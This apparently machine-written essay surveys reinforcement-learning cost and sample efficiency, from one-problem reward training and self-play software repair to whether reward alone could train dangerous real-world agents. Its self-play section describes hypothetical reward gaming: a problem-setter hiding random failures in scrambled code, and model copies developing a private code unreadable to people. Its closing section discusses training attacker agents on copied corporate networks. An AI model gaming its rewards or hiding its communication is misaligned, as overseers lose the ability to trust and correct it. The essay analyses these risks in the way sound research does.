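| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 |
| One example in its instructions, without training | 7.7–19.4 |
| Reward on about 8,000 mathematics problems | 19.5 |
| Reward on 1,389 selected mathematics problems | 25.0 |
| Reward on the DNA problem alone | 30.8 |

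The model needed only one problem but a great many attempts at it. Each of the 140 updates used 128 copies of the problem with 16 attempts at each:

140 × 128 × 16 = 286,720 attempts

Each attempt's reward carried at most one bit, so the rewards contained no more than 36 kilobytes of information in total, but the model's biology score rose from 5.1 to 54.2. It can't have learned that much biology from one question about DNA, so most of the knowledge must have come from pretraining. The second row of the table also suggests this, because an example in the instructions raised the score to as much as 19.4 without changing the model.

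The choice of problem mattered, since training on one geometry problem lowered the mathematics score from 20.4 to 15.5, although it improved most other subjects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work with the same basic finding, in which training on one example worked about as well as training on 7,500.

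### Does reward teach anything new?

Reward does more than bring out existing knowledge. Cheng and colleagues measured reliability as the share of problems that a model solves in all of four attempts, and reach as the share that it solves in at least one of four. On easy problems, training with more attempts per problem mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On hard problems, it mainly extended the model's reach to problems that it had previously failed.

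They also trained on problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. More attempts per problem still increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once, although its average success rate fell.

This is some evidence of new ability, but 128 failures don't prove that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 128 in a row, and one that succeeds in 0.1% has an 88% chance. Training on reward may instead have made very rare solutions common. That can be as useful as a new skill, since nobody can rely on a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts.

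Cheng and colleagues also found support for Ord's worry about breadth. A model trained only on hard problems became substantially worse at easy ones. Mixing easy problems into the training largely prevented this.

A comparison of whole models suggests that the reward stage can add a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, doesn't depend on the reward stage at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

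| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI tried to make GPT-4.5 more capable through much more pretraining, and it predicts text better than the others. But o1 and o3, which had far more training with rewards, score higher on the index. Part of their lead comes from writing much longer reasoning before they answer, rather than from better weights. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* attributes most of the improvement from the first reasoning models to this longer reasoning, which they learned to use through training with rewards.

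### Dividing a budget among attempts, problems and updates

A laboratory has to decide how to spend its training compute. Cheng and colleagues spent about 120,000 hours of H200 chip time on this question, using three models with four to eight billion parameters. They write the budget as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, for example, a budget of about a million attempts allows 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

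With a small budget, few attempts per problem worked best because the model could make many updates. These runs improved quickly and levelled off early. The best number of attempts rose with the budget, to about 512 on the easy problems. Using 2,048 brought no further benefit.

More attempts reduce the noise in each update, as large batches did in hide-and-seek. They also help the model improve on many problems at once, whereas with few attempts it tended to get better at some problems and worse at others. But the number of problems limits how many attempts are useful. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts fell to 256, and with 512 the model overfit.

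The best number of attempts per problem was lower on hard problems, even though successes there are rare. This is because large groups of attempts often use most of their compute on problems the model still can't solve at all. Smaller groups allow more updates on problems it has begun to solve.

On the easy set, changing the number of problems per batch moved the final score by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of attempts. All of these were mathematics problems that the model answered without tools, so the best settings for agents may differ.

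### How much ability does more compute buy?

Ord argues that reward training scales poorly. From charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, he estimates that raising a score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reward training, an average of 15 points for every tenfold increase. Letting the model think 100 times as long produces the same rise from 20% to 80%.

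Part of the reason may be that attempts get longer during training. DeepSeek-R1's grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many updates.

The early gains still required little extra compute, because reward training began as a tiny part of the total. If reward training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total compute by about 9%. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that reward training for Grok 4 already used as much compute as pretraining by July 2025. Ord therefore expected in October 2025 that the period of scaling reward training with little extra total compute would end after perhaps one more tenfold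 increase.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on reward scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fast. Evidence from 2026 supports the second point. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its models that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, but some of the models within that limit advanced the state of the art, which suggests that better methods can replace some of the extra compute. Ord's curves describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and newer methods may achieve more with the same compute.

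Outsiders still know little about how companies divide this compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the three measures the company now reports. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reward stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6,900 petaflop/s-days, which is nine times what the optimisers used for OpenAI Five.

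### Self-play with a problem-setter

In Dota 2, self-play supplied opponents of the right strength. A model that repairs software has no opponent, but a copy of the model can set it problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Yu and colleagues list 13 systems in which one agent challenges another in roughly this way.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a single model with 32 billion parameters as both setter and solver. The setter explores a real software project, finds out how to run its tests, and introduces a bug, usually by deleting code or undoing an old improvement. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver receives the missing tests as a description of what the program should do and must repair the code until every test passes. The broken code from a failed repair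 can become a new problem.

The solver earns +1 for a successful repair and −1 otherwise. The setter earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a bug that either all or none of the solver's attempts repair. Otherwise it earns

1 − 1.8s

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. This formula favours hard bugs, but a bug that is too hard will probably defeat every attempt. If the solver makes eight attempts and each has a probability p of success, the setter can expect

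1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This comes to −0.28 for p = 0.05, 0.34 for p = 0.2 and 0.09 for p = 0.5. Wei and colleagues put the best value of p at around 0.2, where each attempt provides about 0.7 bits of information.

Training took 150 updates and about 2.5 billion tokens on 512 H100 chips. The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It scored higher throughout training than a copy that trained on the same projects with descriptions and tests that people had prepared.

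A solver that practised only on bugs from earlier runs did worse, which suggests that it helps when the problems change along with the solver. The exact reward formula mattered less. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the setter for any valid bug, regardless of difficulty, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn much from.

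This self-play came after pretraining, so the model did not learn from reward alone. It could already program, and it practised on projects people had written. Wei and colleagues consider those projects essential. They argue that someone who practised only with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but not what real software contains.

### When the setter's best strategy teaches nothing

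Unlike a chess or Go player, who must improve to keep beating an improving opponent, a problem-setter can keep winning without improving. Wei and colleagues describe two strategies that would earn the problem-setter high rewards while the solver stops learning.

In one, the setter adds code that fails at random, so that every repair has a 20% chance of passing the tests. It then scrambles the program so thoroughly that the solver can't find the added code. The setter always gets its ideal success rate, and the solver can't improve on it. Requiring tests to give consistent results doesn't help, because the setter can calculate a seemingly random outcome from the text of each repair.

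The other strategy is simpler. If the solver often fails at long multiplication, the setter can keep adding digits to the numbers. This keeps the problems at the right difficulty indefinitely, but the solver practises only multiplication.

These are theoretical strategies for a very capable setter, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model found them. They did see a milder problem when they simply asked the model to introduce bugs. It settled on trivial one-line changes, from which the solver learned less. Their remedies are to base problems on large and varied collections of real code and to stop the setter from moving far from its original instructions. Both limit how far self-play can go, whereas more self-play is normally better in a two-player contest.

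Two copies of a language model trained by self-play could develop a private code that suits their game better than English, just as driving agents trained by self-play can develop habits that only other copies understand. Wei and colleagues therefore advise against using self-play to improve communication with people unless the training continues to include human language.

### Ten thousand years of tasks?

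If reward mostly strengthens the skills a model practises, broad ability requires a broad collection of tasks. In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues estimated how large the collection would have to be. They are hiring engineers to build training environments, so they have a commercial interest in a high figure.

Their estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of nonstop work to solve them all. They then assume that a future model will use 1,000 times as much compute for its reward stage, about as much as the largest pretraining runs, and that the number of tasks will grow in proportion:

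6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

They round this to about 10,000 years. This task time counts each problem once, however often the model attempts it, so it is not comparable with OpenAI Five's 45,000 years, which count every game it played. With 16 attempts per problem, 10,000 years of tasks would mean 160,000 years of practice at human speed.

The estimate depends on an assumption about how much compute the reward stage will use, not on a measurement of how many tasks broad skill requires. Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 used less than a sixth of the assumed compute in all of their training. At Barnett and colleagues' ratio, that much compute would correspond to at most 1,000 years of tasks, even if the reward stage had used all of it. Barnett and colleagues may still be right that task variety will be the bottleneck. To get enough tasks, they propose having models rebuild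 existing programs from detailed specifications, because a checker can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's.

### What such agents can do in late 2026

Agents trained in this way now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

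OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's results, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At that rate, they would grow from an hour and a half to a full working day in about nine months. The analysis predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute, for much the same reason Ord gives.

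Horizons of a day or more are hard to measure precisely because few test tasks are long enough. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. A one-day horizon means that the agent fails about half the tasks that take a person a day.

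## How the cost compares with human practice and grows with the length of the task

The table puts the main training budgets side by side. A dash marks a figure that is unknown or does not apply.

| System | Episodes | Steps | Simulated years | Compute | Human data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, to the fourth strategy | 132 million | 32 billion | 250 | 34 hours, hardware undisclosed | None | Hidden or seen, at each step |
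| OpenAI Five | 500 million | 10 trillion | 45,000 | 770 petaflop/s-days | Item statistics | Win or loss, plus shaped rewards |
| Rerun | 90 million | 1.8 trillion | 7,600 | 150 petaflop/s-days | Item statistics | Win or loss, plus shaped rewards |
| AlphaStar, one main agent | 60 million | 95 billion | 1,100 | 34,000 TPU-hours | 971,000 games | Win or loss, plus following human strategies |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 163 million | 208 billion | 20,000 | 3,100 H100-hours | None | Win, draw or loss |
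| Generals.io agent | 55 million | 40 billion | 630 | 672 H200-hours | None | Win or loss |
| DreamerV3 (Minecraft) | — | 100 million | 0.16 | 214 A100-hours | None | Each of 12 items, plus health |
| Gigaflow (driving) | — | Over 1 trillion | 9,500 | Under 1,920 A100-hours | None | Goals, lanes, collisions and traffic rules |
| Racing drone | — | 100 million | 0.03 | 50 minutes on one workstation | None | Progress towards the next gate |
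| Language model, DNA problem | 287,000 | — | — | — | Pretraining text | Correct answer |
| DeepSeek-R1, reward stage | — | — | — | 6,900 petaflop/s-days | Pretraining text | Mostly correct answers |

Some of these figures are estimates, and the petaflop/s-days for the two Dota 2 agents cover only the machines that updated the network.

All of these systems practised on tasks that a computer could restart at any time, and a program calculated their rewards. Their budgets differed widely. OpenAI Five had about 1.4 million times as much simulated experience as the racing drone.

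The number of games varies much less than the number of steps. The six agents trained on competitive games played between 55 million and 500 million games each, although a game of Dota 2 has about 80 times as many steps as a game of hide-and-seek. Without OpenAI Five, whose ten months of training included a lot of development, the range is 55 to 163 million. The narrow range may be partly chance, since the teams stopped training at different levels of skill. The number of games also depends on the method, as DeepNash played 5.5 billion games of Stratego. But the pattern suggests that longer games require more training mainly because each game has more steps, not because the agent has to play many more games.

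### How much practice a person needs

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, gave a human figure for Dota 2 in a 2018 interview with The Verge. As thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches* reports, he assumed that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a professional. OpenAI Five's experience before it beat the world champions comes to

45,000 years × 8,760 hours ≈ 394 million hours

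or roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as much. Brockman's own comparison, which BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* also quotes, was that the agents played "100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". By a lifetime he evidently meant the hours needed to turn professional, because the agents were then playing 180 years a day, or about 1.6 million hours.

Hilton and colleagues estimated a much smaller ratio for a version of Dota 2 with one hero on each side. They estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as their agent did after 5 billion steps, which makes the agent 100 to 1,000 times less sample-efficient. They call this estimate crude. The factor is consistent with converting steps to hours at 30 steps a second, the game's frame rate. If the agent acted 7.5 times a second, as OpenAI Five did, the same number of steps would represent four times as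 many hours.

The table shows how much the ratio depends on what one counts.

| Comparison | Agent's hours | Person's hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five and a professional | 394 million | 12,000–20,000 | 20,000–33,000 |
| Rerun and a professional | 67 million | 12,000–20,000 | 3,300–5,500 |
| One-hero Dota 2, lower skill | 46,000 | 50–500 | 100–1,000 |
| OpenAI Five and a professional's whole life | 394 million | 129,000–137,000 | 3,000 |
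| Rerun and a professional's whole life | 67 million | 129,000–137,000 | 500 |

OpenAI Five's ratio is high partly because it spent months training with unfinished settings, which Rerun avoided. The one-hero ratio is low partly because the game is simpler and the level of skill is lower, and the last improvements in skill take the most practice. Hilton and colleagues also based that ratio on results extrapolated to an infinitely wide network, which needs fewer samples than any real one.

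Comparing an agent's practice with a person's is arguably unfair, because people don't start from random weights. Someone who opens Dota 2 for the first time already knows what a map, an enemy and a retreat are, and can read a guide or ask a friend. Hilton and colleagues made such a comparison in StarPilot, the simple shooting game, slowed to three frames a second. A person scored about 20 points after a few attempts, while an agent would need 18 million steps to reach that score, by their extrapolation, or around 10,000 times as many as the person. They don't consider the comparison fair, because much of the agent's training went into learning to recognise shapes on a screen.

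The last two rows of the table roughly account for prior knowledge by adding 16 waking hours a day for the first 20 years of life to the human practice time. The ratio for OpenAI Five falls about tenfold but is still in the thousands. This adjustment leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, which nobody knows how to convert into hours of practice. Training from scratch needs far more practice than a person does, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from a worse learning method and how much from starting with nothing.

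### Pretrained models in unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark compares people with agents that, like them, start with a great deal of knowledge. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, counts how many actions the player needs.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers 2m to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best AI score of 0.37%. The scoring squares an agent's efficiency relative to people, so a model that solves a level with ten times as many actions as a person gets only about 1%.

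By November the best models had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the most detailed comparison with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill, and count only those who completed the level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was originally the second-best person, a stricter standard that gave luck too much influence because one unlucky early choice could put the best possible result out of reach.

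Astra's result also depends on the software around the model. It scored up to 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between requests, but at most 62.7% when it could keep only its notes. It used the notes to track objects, rules and plans, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

Learning something new therefore doesn't always require a large number of attempts. An agent that starts with enough knowledge can learn a small game in fewer actions than a person. But the count excludes both the agent's pretraining and the person's childhood. The games also have fixed rules and no adaptable opponent, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Astra's best runs used few actions but cost $17,000 to $24,000 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

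### How skill grows with experience and network size

A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, so researchers can forecast the benefit of more compute. Rewards in a game rise less smoothly. In StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20.

Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill in units of compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a network of any size to the same score with the same method. If an agent scores 15 points, and the fewest operations that can train a network to 15 points is 10¹⁶, the agent's intrinsic performance is 10¹⁶, however many operations its own training used.

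Measured this way, performance followed a power law in every environment they tested:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters in the network, and E is the number of environment steps. The other symbols are constants fitted for each environment. The first term is the handicap from having too small a network, and the second is the handicap from too little experience. Increasing only the network's size or only the amount of practice can't remove both handicaps.

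A larger compute budget is therefore best spent on both a larger network and more experience. In one-hero Dota 2, the best network size grew with the 0.76th power of compute, so ten times as much compute was best spent on a network 5.8 times as large and 1.7 times as much experience. Further progress still took much more compute. In CoinRun, where the agent either reaches a coin or fails, halving the ratio of failures to successes took four to six times as much.

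The exponents were in a similar range to those for language models, but the training needed differed greatly between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on one-hero Dota 2 as on labelling handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues suggest this is because the consequences of an action take longer to appear in Dota 2.

### Why a longer horizon needs more samples

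One experiment isolated the effect of the horizon by turning digit labelling into a reinforcement learning task. At each step the agent sees a handwritten digit and names it, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next digit is random, so an answer affects only the immediate reward.

The researchers then made the algorithm behave as if answers had lasting effects. It credited each answer with the rewards for later digits too, using a discount factor of

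γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

where h is the horizon length. With h = 1 the discount factor is zero, and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, the algorithm mixes in the results of hundreds of later answers. If the agent correctly labels a 7 and then gets the next four digits wrong, those four failures count against its answer to the 7.

These unrelated rewards are pure noise, and their variance adds up:

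(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × variance of one reward = ¼ (h + 1/h − 2) × variance of one reward

The noise is zero at h = 1, about 3.5 times the variance of a single reward at h = 16, and 63.5 times at h = 256. The policy gradient also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the horizon, such as which digits happen to be in the batch. Its total variance is therefore a fixed amount plus an amount that grows almost in proportion to h. The agent can average out the extra noise with a proportionally larger batch, so the number of samples it needs is

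samples ≈ a + b × h

Here a is the number of steps the agent would need if the algorithm credited each answer only with its own reward, and b is the number added by each one-step increase in the horizon. Hilton and colleagues measured how many steps the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy, and the results fit this line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

The fixed part matters for short horizons. Suppose a is 1 million and b is 10,000. Extending the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the requirement by only 9%, from 1.01 million samples to 1.1 million. Extending it from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises the requirement almost tenfold, from 101 million samples to just over 1 billion.

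The formula also fits the narrow range of game counts in the table of budgets. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the horizon, and the horizon grows with the length of the game, the number of games stays about the same.

However, digit labelling leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. An untrained agent names the right digit one time in ten, so it gets useful rewards from the start. It never has to discover a chain of actions like box surfing, where the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The steps are also independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect later ones. For tasks with these difficulties, linear growth is an optimistic estimate unless the designers can supply easier versions or intermediate rewards.

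In another respect the test was too pessimistic, because it switched off the part of the algorithm that uses a value function to shorten the wait before an action gets credit. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the relevant delay is the one for the skills the agent is currently learning, and that this delay may lengthen as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback.

### Horizon length in the biological-anchors forecast

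How the number of samples needed grows with the horizon is important in a well-known forecast of when AI might transform society. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how many parameters such an AI would need, an approach called biological anchors. She then used scaling laws to estimate the compute required to train a network of that size.

In Cotra's forecast, as Hilton and colleagues describe it, the amount of training data required is proportional to the "effective horizon length", so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much data. The effective horizon accounts for delayed consequences as well as rare rewards, noise and other things that make feedback less useful.

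The digit experiment supports this for the delay itself, though only part of the requirement is proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part dominates, multiplying the whole requirement by the horizon gives too high an estimate. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether the fixed part is negligible in realistic tasks. They also did not test rare rewards or other sources of noise, which might change the exponents as well.

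Such a forecast extrapolates so far that small differences in the exponent change it greatly. If the best network size grows as the 0.76 power of compute, as in one-hero Dota 2, a network a thousand times as large needs about 9,000 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.5, which careful work on language models found, it needs a million times as much. Hilton and colleagues say they can't tell from their measurements which exponent is right for reinforcement learning.

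### Predicting runs a hundred times as large

Intrinsic performance measures skill by the compute needed to reach it, so researchers can't use it to predict what score more compute will produce. To address this problem, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced scores with an Elo rating in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026). Their games have only one player, so two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the higher score wins each level.

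The study used a simple policy-gradient algorithm to train agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. It fitted its laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times as much compute as the largest run. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, so the agent trained with ten times the compute scored higher on about 80% of levels.

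| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Elo at 10 times the compute | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Actual Elo | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted Elo at 100 times the compute | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Actual Elo | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the compute, both predictions were about 80 points too high. An agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one on 61% of levels, compared with 50% for an equally good agent. The predictions are still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a large run, but both were too high, which may mean the gains are starting to slow.

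The largest Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, more than double the previous record of 20.6%. It took 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the previous record-holder. Zheng and colleagues accepted the extra frames because they were trying to save compute, not samples. In their two games, the best use of ten times as much compute involved about 3.7 times as much experience, a larger increase than Hilton and colleagues had found for one-hero Dota 2.

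In Craftax, a smooth overall trend also hid irregular learning. As compute increased, the best network size temporarily fell. The agents had first learned to fight enemies, then discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another required no extra capacity, so a smaller network that could practise more did better. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, a known problem in which one source of reward suppresses what the agent could learn from another. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

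The study's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days, less than a thousandth of what Rerun used. The study shows that reinforcement learning can be predictable within one game and one method, but it doesn't provide a way to predict from a new task's description how many samples or how much compute the task will need.

### If feedback takes a week

Brockman said of any problem that a computer can simulate at sufficient scale that "there's no barrier to what you can do with this," according to PCGamesInsider.biz. Berner and colleagues suggest more cautiously that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. After beating the world champions, OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience needed can be impractical without a simulator.

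Suppose an agent has to learn a task in the real world, and each attempt takes a week to produce a result. If it needs as many attempts as OpenAI Five needed games, the total experience is

500 million weeks ÷ 52 ≈ 9.6 million years

Finishing in one year would require about 9.6 million copies of the agent working in parallel, each on its own attempt. Better methods would reduce that number. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, and the second row of the table assumes the same reduction. The third row uses the number of practice attempts over which a pretrained language model improved at the DNA problem.

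| Attempts needed | Experience at one week each | Copies needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 9.6 million years | 9.6 million |
| 16.7 million | 320,000 years | 320,000 |
| 287,000 | 5,500 years | 5,500 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many attempts a week-long task would take, and no result from Dota 2 or a mathematics problem can establish it. The agent may need many more attempts if success is hard to find by chance, or much less time if the task provides useful signals every hour.

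Extra copies also can't remove the wait for results. Rerun's policy went through about 54,000 versions, each trained on games that recent versions had played. If each version's results took a week to arrive and the next version depended on them, 54,000 versions would take about 1,000 years, however many copies ran at once. Larger batches would reduce the number of versions, and a value function could estimate the outcomes of unfinished attempts, but the value function would first have to be trained on finished ones, probably without the hidden information that a simulator provides. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that hide-and-seek agents whose value function received only what the agents observed never progressed beyond using ramps with the same compute.

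A pretrained model would need much less time. The model that practised on the DNA problem needed only 140 updates, each based on 2,048 attempts. If each update took a week, 2,048 copies could complete the same schedule in 2.7 years.

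## Does the cost rule out dangerous agents trained from reward alone?

If each attempt at a task took a week, an agent that started from random weights might need millions of years of practice, or millions of copies working in parallel. Figures like these suggest a reassuring argument:

1. Learning strategic skill from reward alone takes a very large number of attempts.
2. Nobody can speed up the real world, reset it or run it in thousands of copies.
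3. No simulator covers people, institutions and computer systems together.
4. Therefore, reward alone will not produce dangerous real-world agency at a cost that anyone could pay.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Silver and Sutton (2025) accept much of it but reject its conclusion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they write that the best-known game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. They also expect the slowness of the real world to act as "a natural brake" on AI that improves itself, since a new drug, for example, would still need lengthy trials. Yet they believe agents will soon gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience.

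The argument also assumes that training methods will stay about as inefficient as they are now. And it assumes that an agent has to practise the dangerous activity itself, and can't learn most of what it needs from tasks that take fewer samples and less compute.

### Could far fewer attempts be enough?

Training costs have already fallen a lot, as the agents for Stratego and Generals.io show. But both agents played more than 50 million games, and at a week per game, that would take about a million years.

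A better objection is that people learn to run a business without a million attempts, so some algorithm must be able to learn such things from little experience. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects researchers to find one. He argues that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and that the whole brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome.

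Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away and that training it from random weights will take roughly one gaming graphics chip. That would be a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it.

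However, evolution may have done part of the training. EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, an investor's case for Silver's company, presents evolution as proof that intelligence can arise without anything to imitate. But evolution took billions of years, with survival as the feedback. Byrnes replies that evolution can't have stored much detailed knowledge in the brain, because the genome is small and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with learning.

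This answers only half of the objection, because something short can still be very hard to find. A strategy of 20 decisions is short to write down, but an agent that tries decisions at random may never find it. Researchers can do better than random search, since they can study brains and reason about algorithms, but decades of such work have not yet produced the algorithm that Byrnes expects.

Computing power is probably not what is missing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025:

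3 × 10²³ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3,500 petaflop/s-days

This is between four and five times what the optimisers used for OpenAI Five. But OpenAI Five had 394 million hours of experience, while a person is awake for only about 117,000 hours in 20 years. If the estimate is right, a brain does about 15,000 times as much computation for each hour of experience. DreamerV3, the Minecraft agent, also used more computation to learn from less experience, on a smaller scale.

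Byrnes doesn't defend the figure of one graphics chip in the essay, and several commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that neuroscientists still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, even though their field is old. Another noted that several newer network designs match the transformer, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale.

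Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A problem open since 1859 was solved suddenly, as Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm might be. But a language model did much of the work, which counts against his expectation that such models would remain research tools, much like search engines.

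The need for a huge number of attempts is therefore a limitation of known methods. It is good evidence about how training from scratch will go over the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what is possible.

### Parts of the real world that are already software

A company's computer network consists largely of software, so an attacker can build a copy, practise on it, reset it and run a thousand copies at once. The skills an agent learns on these copies may work on the original network with little change.

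Formal mathematics is an even clearer case, because a proof checker works the same way in training as in use. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more using a proof checker. AlphaProof still needed the human proofs to get started.

An agent with random weights would have the same trouble getting started on a computer network, because it would almost never type a working command by chance. Its designers could let it choose whole commands from a menu, or start it one step away from its goal, as the Generals.io team did by placing the two bases close together. Such help might be enough to produce a useful attacker.

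But a copied network doesn't include the people who run the original. Security staff notice odd behaviour, talk to each other and change their defences, and a dangerous agent in the real world would also have to overcome this resistance. Developers could train a second agent as the defender, but the attacker might then learn to beat that agent rather than a human team, much as self-taught driving policies learned habits that worked best among copies of themselves.

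An agent might be able to collect its experience directly from people. Silver and Sutton imagine assistants that learn over months or years from signals in the world. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. If ten million people used such an assistant and each provided one result a week, 500 million attempts would take 50 weeks.

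That schedule works only for an agent that people want to use from the first day. Nobody would keep using a tutor that began by producing random letters. The company would have to pretrain the tutor first, and then it would no longer be learning from reward alone. An agent that starts from nothing still learns very slowly in the parts of the real world that a computer can't simulate.

### Can a simulator include people and institutions?

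In the same LessWrong discussion, Byrnes says other researchers might teach an AI to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from many successful restaurants, or by building a "Sim Restaurant" for it to practise in. He points out that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist. The simulator would need customers who tell their friends about a bad meal, suppliers who deliver late and cooks who quit. The agent would also learn to exploit the designers' mistakes, as the hide-and-seek agents did with box surfing.

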